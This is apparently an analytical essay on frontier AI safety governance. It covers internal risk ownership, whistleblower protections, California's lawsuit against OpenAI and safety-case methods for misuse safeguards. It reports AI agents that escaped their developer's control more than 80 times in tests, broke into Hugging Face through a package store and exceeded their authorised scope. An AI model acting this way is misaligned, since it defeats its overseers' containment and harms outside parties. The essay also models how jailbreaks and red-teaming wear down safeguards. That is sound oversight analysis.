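Giving each risk a separate owner has some advantages. A biologist can judge a virology test better than a generalist can, and someone who works beside the engineers will probably hear about a broken classifier sooner. Naming one person responsible for cyber risk also makes it harder for everyone to assume that someone else is handling it. A central team can be a weak point too, since a company can silence it by replacing its head. OpenAI had already moved the Preparedness team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024 without announcing it.

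The danger of dividing the work is that separate decisions can add up to something nobody would have approved. Suppose that each of three leads accepts a 2% chance of a severe failure in their own subject. If the risks are independent, the company has accepted a chance of

1 − 0.98^3 ≈ 0.06, or about 6%.

The leads may also require different amounts of evidence without realising it. One may count a safeguard as tested after a week of red-teaming, while another waits for outside confirmation. And some failures don't clearly belong to one lead's subject. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out through a package store in OpenAI's research network, so the cybersecurity lead, the network's managers and the people who ran the test could each have thought the store was someone else's responsibility.

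A head of safety can prevent much of this by setting common standards and asking who covers the gaps. But she then receives all the bad news, so she needs enough independence to pass it on and her own staff to check it. If the leads work in teams that build models or safeguards, their findings come from what auditors call the first line, and sharing a manager does not make them independent.

### Warnings that reached the top

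Sometimes a warning reaches the right people and little changes. In The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, five people familiar with the matter describe security complaints that staff took to senior leaders and the board, beginning before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Some staff came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

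OpenAI responds that it invests heavily in security. In August a senior executive reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security, according to one of the newspaper's sources. Outsiders can't tell whether the earlier complaints influenced the decision, because the Hugging Face attack had just given OpenAI a much stronger reason to act.

The complaints also show why a company might have good reasons for secrecy. One complaint was that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects. In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A company will naturally respond to such cases by restricting information. But people who check safeguards need to see other teams' work, and these restrictions can prevent that.

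Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, had also taken security concerns to the board. According to his account, which Mowshowitz examines in *OpenAI #8*, the company objected to a document he had shared with outside researchers but also told him that his memo to the board had counted against him. OpenAI has denied that his concerns led to his dismissal. His case closely resembles the 2026 one, and Wang has said that she and her colleagues were not the first to leave in suspicious circumstances. But two disputed cases don't establish a pattern, particularly when outsiders don't have the company's records of either.

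### California's allegations

California's lawsuit against OpenAI goes further and blames the company's culture for the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models, and misled the public about how closely it supervised those tests. The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief", which is usual at this stage and means it has yet to prove them.

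The California Attorney General also cites OpenAI's admission that its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in tests. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these were cases OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Many may have been minor. Somebody inside the company was apparently able to identify and count such failures, even if the public heard the total only from a lawsuit.

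OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also said that OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general. The state disputes that last claim, complaining that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

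Even if the factual allegations are true, the claim about culture needs more evidence. OpenAI has admitted that staff saw warning signs and let the tests continue. They might have let them continue because managers rewarded speed, or because nobody understood what the agents' messages meant. Emails from the time, or sworn testimony from the people on call, could help a court decide which explanation is right.

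The penalties are less of a threat than the possible court orders. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Eighty violations by each of the two named defendants would total $400,000, though a court could count violations in a way that produced a much larger sum. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it works.

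### How far to trust testimony

Most of this evidence comes from people who chose to speak or had a lawsuit to win. Employees happy with their company's checks have little reason to call a journalist, and frightened ones may not dare to. Even the letter Wang signed had only 1,386 signatories, which she guessed was 8% to 10% of staff at the leading AI companies. The rest of the staff may have disagreed with it, feared signing it or never seen it.

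The people who do speak know only part of what happened. Korbak knows what he said to METR but may not know what else OpenAI's investigators found, and OpenAI won't publish those findings. Both sides have something to protect, because the researchers need their reputations to find other work and OpenAI faces lawsuits while preparing to sell shares to the public.

Testimony is most useful when it tells an investigator where to look. Once records confirm what a witness said about a safeguard, the witness's motives hardly matter. A claim about why a manager dismissed someone is much harder to check.

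These problems also make companies hard to compare. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September drew great attention because of his warnings about AI, but he resigned, and his case is not evidence that Anthropic punishes dissent. If there were no public disputes at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, that could mean that staff there raise concerns freely and get answers, or that they keep quiet.

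### Why bad news is costly to report

An engineer who reports a weak classifier just before a launch may delay work that hundreds of colleagues want to finish. The report is certain to annoy them, but the misuse it would prevent may never happen. DePue's remark suggests that senior managers make a similar calculation about their competitors.

Pay strengthens this pressure. An employee who holds $2 million in company shares and expects a damaging disclosure to lower their value by 5% would expect to lose $100,000 by making it, while nearly all the benefit would go to other people. Safety staff with shares would also lose money if their company caused a disaster, which gives them some reason to speak up, but a disaster is less certain and usually further away.

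The *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024) describes how OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company after leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in April 2024, was prepared to give up shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth rather than sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. The company dropped the condition after it became public.

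Confidentiality rules can have a similar effect, especially when they are vague. Neither side in the 2026 case argues that OpenAI should have no secrets, but a useful description of a weak safeguard often includes something about how the system works. Unless the company says in advance which details staff may share, it can decide afterwards that almost any detailed warning broke the rules.

The company also decides who keeps the job of checking it. Korbak had argued internally that METR was not getting enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Both concerns were legitimate, but OpenAI's management decided how much METR could see and later decided that it no longer trusted Korbak. No public evidence shows that the disagreement caused management to lose trust in him, but a colleague could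 easily conclude that it did.

### Channels and protections

The most obvious remedy is to let staff bypass their managers and go directly to the board. At OpenAI, this means the Safety and Security Committee, which became an independent board committee under Zico Kolter in 2024, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The committee can delay a release, but the company's leadership briefs it on safety tests, so it especially needs other sources of information.

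Directors also have a legal reason to listen. Not For Private Gain (2026), which campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring, explains that the company's agreements with two state attorneys general require directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when they make safety and security decisions. On paper, this removes one of the pressures described above for directors, but it doesn't help an engineer whose manager is worried about a launch date.

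Technical expertise on the board should also help, because a director who knows the subject is more likely to notice when a reassuring summary leaves something out. The OpenAI Foundation has appointed Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment research, and expects him to strengthen the committee's work.

There is little public evidence of how well the committee has worked. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI when the committee had learned of the agents' break-ins and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. The answers would reveal much more than another description of the committee's powers. Staff who have access to directors can still lose their jobs. Balesni was dismissed after discussing his proposal with a board member, and Aschenbrenner after writing to the board.

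Anonymous reporting should protect people better. In the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full, employees asked for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked for a promise not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because these mainly cover illegal acts, and no law yet covered many of the dangers from AI.

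It is hard to stay anonymous in a small team. If only four people know that a monitor missed part of the traffic, a manager who reads an anonymous report about it can probably guess who wrote it. A company can make guessing harder by having the recipient combine several reports or open a wider review, so that the complaint looks like a routine question.

California has since turned some of these ideas into law. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection covers reports of a serious danger, or of a breach of the Act, made to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and regularly pass what it receives to their directors. But outside evaluators such as METR aren't on the list of recipients. An employee who tells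 an evaluator that a safeguard is failing may therefore have less protection than one who tells the state, even if the company invited the evaluator in.

Without identifying anyone, companies could provide better evidence that their reporting channels work. They could publish how many reports they received, how many led to a change in a safeguard and how many of the people who filed reports still worked there a year later. They could also let an outside body review any dismissal of someone who had recently reported a safety problem. In OpenAI's case, such a body could have read the evidence the company won't release and told the public whether that evidence supported the decision.

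## How safety cases turn test results into a decision

Before releasing a model, a company has to combine its attack tests, incident records, outside reviews and staff warnings into one judgement about whether the safeguards are good enough. Other dangerous industries have long done this with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also describes a safety case as a defensible argument, so the people who write one must be able to answer critics.

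A safety case covers only the use it describes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) quotes a British defence standard that limits a safety case to "a given application in a given environment". A case for a chatbot doesn't cover the same model once it can run programs on a company's network. The paper also distinguishes two kinds of argument. A developer whose model is too weak to help with a weapon can make an inability case. Once the model has the dangerous ability, the developer needs a control case, which depends on the safeguards.

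*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough both to develop and to release.

### The parts of a safety case

The examples in this table are invented.

| Part | Example for a chatbot's protection against biological misuse |
|---|---|
| Claim | Releasing the chatbot adds less than an agreed amount of expected harm |
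| Argument | Novices need weeks of help, the safeguards make that help slow to get, and most novices will give up |
| Evidence | Hours per jailbreak, classifier error rates, and records showing that the classifier ran on every route |
| Assumptions | Real attackers are no more skilled than the red team, and a few answers are not enough to build a weapon |
| Conditions for reopening | A public jailbreak, a new product, a more capable model or an outage of the classifier |

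A list of passed tests supplies only some of the evidence for a decision. Anthropic's classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 known jailbreak examples, but whether that is enough depends on how often attackers can try, whether they will use known methods, and whether the classifier runs on the route they choose. The writer of a safety case has to state each of these assumptions, so critics can challenge them separately. Missing tests are also easier to notice in a safety case than in a list of passed tests, because they leave a claim unsupported.

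### Measuring the effort an attack takes

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out such an argument for a hypothetical developer. Several of them worked at Redwood Research or the UK AI Security Institute. Their main claim is that the AI assistant doesn't raise the expected harm from one class of misuse above a threshold, such as a number of deaths per year. They support it with three further claims:

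- The only serious danger in this class comes from novices who follow one particular path to causing harm.
- The safeguards and the company's procedures keep that danger below the threshold.
- The safeguards will stay in place.

A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks.

The developer first has experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers try to get them answered, and the developer records how many answers each person has obtained after each hour of work. This produces a curve for each attacker, which contains more information than a pass or fail. Suppose attacker A needs 40 hours for the first answer and one hour for each answer after that, while attacker B needs ten hours for every answer. After 30 hours, A has no answers and B has three. After 50 hours, A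 has 11 and B has five. A universal jailbreak would produce a curve like A's, and a developer who stopped the test at 30 hours would miss it.

Clymer and colleagues specify the red team's incentives. Contractors receive a wage plus a bonus for beating the safeguards, the developer drops those who do much worse than their peers, and nobody on the red team should own shares in the company. Retraining the safeguards on the red team's attacks might make them good at stopping only these particular attackers, so the developer doesn't do this except through the routine patching that would also happen after release.

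Account bans are awkward to test because a banned red-teamer stops producing data. OpenAI switched bans off for the UK institute's tests. Clymer and colleagues propose using two red teams. In the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their scores. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and that time sets the penalty for each ban. If a new account takes five hours and a red-teamer would have lost ten accounts, the developer adds 50 hours.

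### From effort to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues turn hours into harm with what they call an uplift model. Experts estimate how many novices make an attempt each year, how long they are willing to keep trying, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time with an unguarded assistant. The safeguards then use up some of that time. In symbols,

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q).

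Here *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is how many a novice makes per day with an unguarded assistant, and *E*(*r*) is the time spent getting past the safeguards. An attacker who does 20 days of useful work and spends 40 days on jailbreaks has the same chance of success as someone who does 20 days of useful work without safeguards.

The expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the average chance of success and the harm per success. The developer subtracts the harm that would happen without the assistant, because some people might succeed anyway.

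Suppose that novices make 20 attempts a year and give each one 200 hours. Without the assistant, 0.1% succeed, and with an unguarded assistant 1% do. The safeguards add two hours of jailbreaking to each hour of useful work, leaving about 67 useful hours, and experts put the chance of success after 67 hours at 0.2%. The assistant then adds

20 × 0.002 − 20 × 0.001 = 0.02

successes a year, compared with 0.18 if it had no safeguards. If a success kills 1,000 people on average, that is 20 expected deaths a year instead of 180. A company with a threshold of 50 would release the model.

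But if the experts should have said 0.4% instead of 0.2%, the answer triples to 60 expected deaths, and the company should not release it. Nobody can run an experiment to learn which figure is right. In the example case, expert judgement is the only evidence for the model's assumptions and the numbers that go into it.

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the assumptions are false, though they think a developer can choose all of them cautiously. For instance, they assume a fixed number of attempts per year, although an assistant might encourage people who would never have tried alone. They call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that too much caution leads to "crying wolf".

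### Keeping the case true after release

Many more people can attack a model after release, and they can share what they find. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps its red team working, lets it search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, and commits to bringing the risk back down within a month of a warning. If better safeguards don't achieve that, it restricts access.

To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices needed time to make progress. They concede that a month would be far too slow for an attack that takes days, and leave that problem unsolved.

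The claim that the safeguards will stay in place has the weakest support of any in the argument. It rests on the developer's own procedures and on the judgement that an outsider is unlikely to have both the ability and the motive to remove them. The failures that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed often began inside the company, through an open connection, a wrong setting or a stop that didn't happen. A real safety case would need evidence of operating effectiveness, such as regular checks that the classifier runs on every route.

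### An invented jailbreak

A simpler calculation shows how the speed of repair and the difficulty of attack work together. Suppose that it takes 100 expert hours to find a universal jailbreak, that the finder publishes it at once, and that it works for five days before the company blocks it. Suppose also that everyone looking for jailbreaks puts in four expert hours a day between them. A new jailbreak then appears every 25 days on average. If discoveries come at random, the share of days on which at least one jailbreak works is

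1 − e^(−5/25) ≈ 0.18, or 18%.

The last column of the table gives the time an attacker needs to collect 30 days of access.

| Expert hours to find a jailbreak | Days it works | Days with a working jailbreak | Time to collect 30 days of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 18% | 165 days |
| 200 | 5 | 10% | 315 days |
| 50 | 5 | 33% | 91 days |
| 100 | 10 | 33% | 91 days |
| 100 | 2.5 | 10% | 315 days |

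Doubling the effort needed has the same effect as halving the repair time, so the company can choose whichever is cheaper. Neither change makes long-term access impossible, but a novice may not keep trying for ten months.

The most important assumption is that outsiders spend four hours a day on attacks, because that number is mostly a guess, whereas red-teaming gives an estimate of the 100 hours and repair drills give part of the five days. If outsiders spent 40 hours a day, a jailbreak would work on 86% of days. Participants in Anthropic's public demonstration spent about 3,700 hours in one week, or roughly 530 a day, although prize money attracted them.

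The five days also have to include the time before the company notices the jailbreak. A criminal who keeps one private may be able to use it for much longer, though fewer people then benefit.

### Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic made an argument of this kind in its 2025 safeguards report, without an uplift model or a numerical threshold. It thought that nobody could yet base an estimate of this risk on solid statistics, so it read its own standard as a requirement to find the most likely ways AI could help someone make and use a weapon, and to put significant obstacles in the way. It measured harm against a world in which attackers had only the tools of 2023. This baseline is stricter than a comparison with rivals' latest models, which would let a company always claim that its own model added very little.

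Anthropic acknowledged that someone could read the standard more strictly, as requiring it to block every path or stop every attack, but rejected that reading as disproportionately burdensome. That position is reasonable, but the same company wrote the standard, interpreted it and judged that it had passed.

The argument covers seven ways an attacker could get prolonged help from the model: using a public universal jailbreak, finding a private one, buying one, abusing a trusted customer's exemption, stealing the model's weights, using a copy someone else stole, or asking innocent-looking questions. Anthropic considered the public jailbreak the most important. It considered the other six unlikely, mainly because each would require an attacker to get past another safeguard or stay ahead of everyone looking for the same flaw.

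Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less", and to make the model's answers at least somewhat worse. It didn't publish a calculation behind this estimate. If each jailbreak worked for five days, the method used in the table would imply a new one every 22 to 47 days. Anyone who recorded when jailbreaks appeared and stopped working could check the estimate.

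Even if the estimate is right, a patient attacker might still get enough help. Access on one day in ten adds up to nine days over a three-month project, and Anthropic expected an attacker to need dozens of answers, which would fit into that time. The protection is much better if the attacker needs help at moments they can't choose, such as when an experiment fails.

In the report, Anthropic listed changes that would reopen the argument, including public jailbreaks, differences between products, leaked credentials and a black-market price above its bounty. If a change could materially weaken the argument, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, must investigate and act within 30 days. The officer must also consider these points before Anthropic releases a new kind of model or offers an old one in a new product.

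### Risk Reports

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, in force since February 2026, introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic says quantify risk across all its deployed models. This is a big change from 2025, when the company considered confident numbers about catastrophic misuse unfeasible. A number gives critics something definite to dispute, though it may still depend on expert guesses like those in the uplift model. Covering all the models together also makes sense, because an attacker can pick the one with the weakest safeguards.

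That month Anthropic also judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but it found this inability case increasingly difficult to establish and more dependent on subjective judgement than it liked. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required an argument about such risks only for models above the threshold.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

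OpenAI has begun to apply safety cases to training, before there is a product to release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

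The guidelines call for evidence about the model's alignment, its containment and the monitoring. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, developers should measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels that block further progress. They should use versions of the model saved during training to attack the sandbox and every service the model can reach. They should also keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use by employees or customers.

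The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that, under OpenAI's proposal, several senior managers would review the safety case, such as a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each could veto the training run. The research leaders would be accountable for the safety case and any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews.

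A veto is stronger than the power of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of spotting a serious flaw. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of them spots it is 87.5% (1 − 0.5^3). If all three read the same summary and trust the same engineers, the chance may be little better than 50%. Some of the reviewers also run the research that a veto would stop.

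| Argument | Who writes it | Who challenges it | Who approves it | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 report | Anthropic | Outside experts advised on the threats. The public version names no challenger for the argument | Anthropic's management | A redacted version, without the detailed threat models |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Anthropic | Outside reviewers, when the policy or the Long-Term Benefit Trust calls for them. The Trust must approve the choice | Anthropic's management. The Trust has no veto over releases | The public version of each report |
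| OpenAI's safety cases for training | Research teams, whose leaders answer for it | Senior managers, including the head of safety | The same managers, each with a veto | The guidelines, which do not include a completed case |

Control Room requires approved safety cases for agents' jobs. OpenAI now also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and wrote in November that these requirements were slowing model releases.

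### Decisions not to go ahead

A procedure that always ends in approval is hard to tell from a formality, so decisions against a release or a training run are useful evidence that the procedure has an effect. OpenAI made several in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that in August the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and stopped internal work with Astra until it had moved that work to systems that met stricter security controls. Here OpenAI named a condition for restarting, but outsiders couldn't check when the company had met it.

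In late September, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to a model it had released only weeks earlier. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that when OpenAI ships a model to users, "we have an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" (quoted in RedState's *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch*, 2026). Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

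This is a plausible reason, given how OpenAI's agents had behaved that summer. But the public accounts leave out how often the model exceeded its scope, what rate would have been acceptable, how GPT-6 Astra did on the same tests, and who recommended the decision. Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI had written a safety case for the release. News of the decision came on the day OpenAI published its guidelines, which cover only training. In November, OpenAI said it had held the model back because it needed more time, so it may still release a version.

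The decision is still more informative than an approval would have been, because OpenAI gave up a product just before its annual developers' conference. It shows that bad test results can stop a release at OpenAI, but not how bad they have to be.

### Arguments written to reach a conclusion

Someone writing a safety case starts from the claim that the system is safe and looks for support, so they can easily persuade themselves that it's true, especially with a launch date approaching. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in October that the company's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI responds that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson's complaint isn't specifically about safety cases, but a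 safety case would have the same problem if it were written under the same deadline, even though it is longer than a launch report.

One remedy is to appoint someone to argue the other side. Anthropic has done this for sabotage by having an internal stress-testing team review its report. A challenger to a misuse case might try to show that nine days of access are enough, or that a private jailbreak would keep working for months. The challenger needs enough time to do the work, and the company should publish at least an outline of the objections it rejected.

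Outside readers can do some of this too. OpenAI presents its new embedded assessments as complementing its safety cases, and Apollo Research's assignment looks much like the top of one. As Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out, Apollo will test four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
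- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Testing claims like these is more useful than repeating a benchmark, because a single counterexample could refute the third claim. However, the public may not see everything behind the conclusions. METR said OpenAI had redacted some findings from the earlier pilot inside the company, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint.

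Outside readers are less help with assumptions that nobody can test, such as how many people would attempt an attack. For these, a company can choose pessimistic values, publish the range it considered and state which values would reverse the decision. In the uplift example, the company would state that it would not have released the model if the chance of success after 67 hours were above 0.35%. Experts who disagree about the exact figure might still agree on whether it is above 0.35%.

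Existing evidence also becomes less reliable with each new model. Attack results for an unchanged classifier may still be useful when the company puts a stronger model behind it, but a degraded answer from the stronger model could help an attacker more than a full answer from the old one, so the company would have to estimate the attacker's chances of success again. Anthropic handles this with its list of triggers and its check before each new kind of model, which is better than waiting for an annual review.

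However, a trigger works only if someone recognises it. OpenAI's staff saw agents misusing the package store in June 2026 and let the run continue. Anthropic's 30-day rule applies when the company learns of "a meaningful change", and people under pressure to launch can disagree about what is meaningful. A rule that reopens the case whenever a universal jailbreak has worked for more than five days would be harder to dispute.
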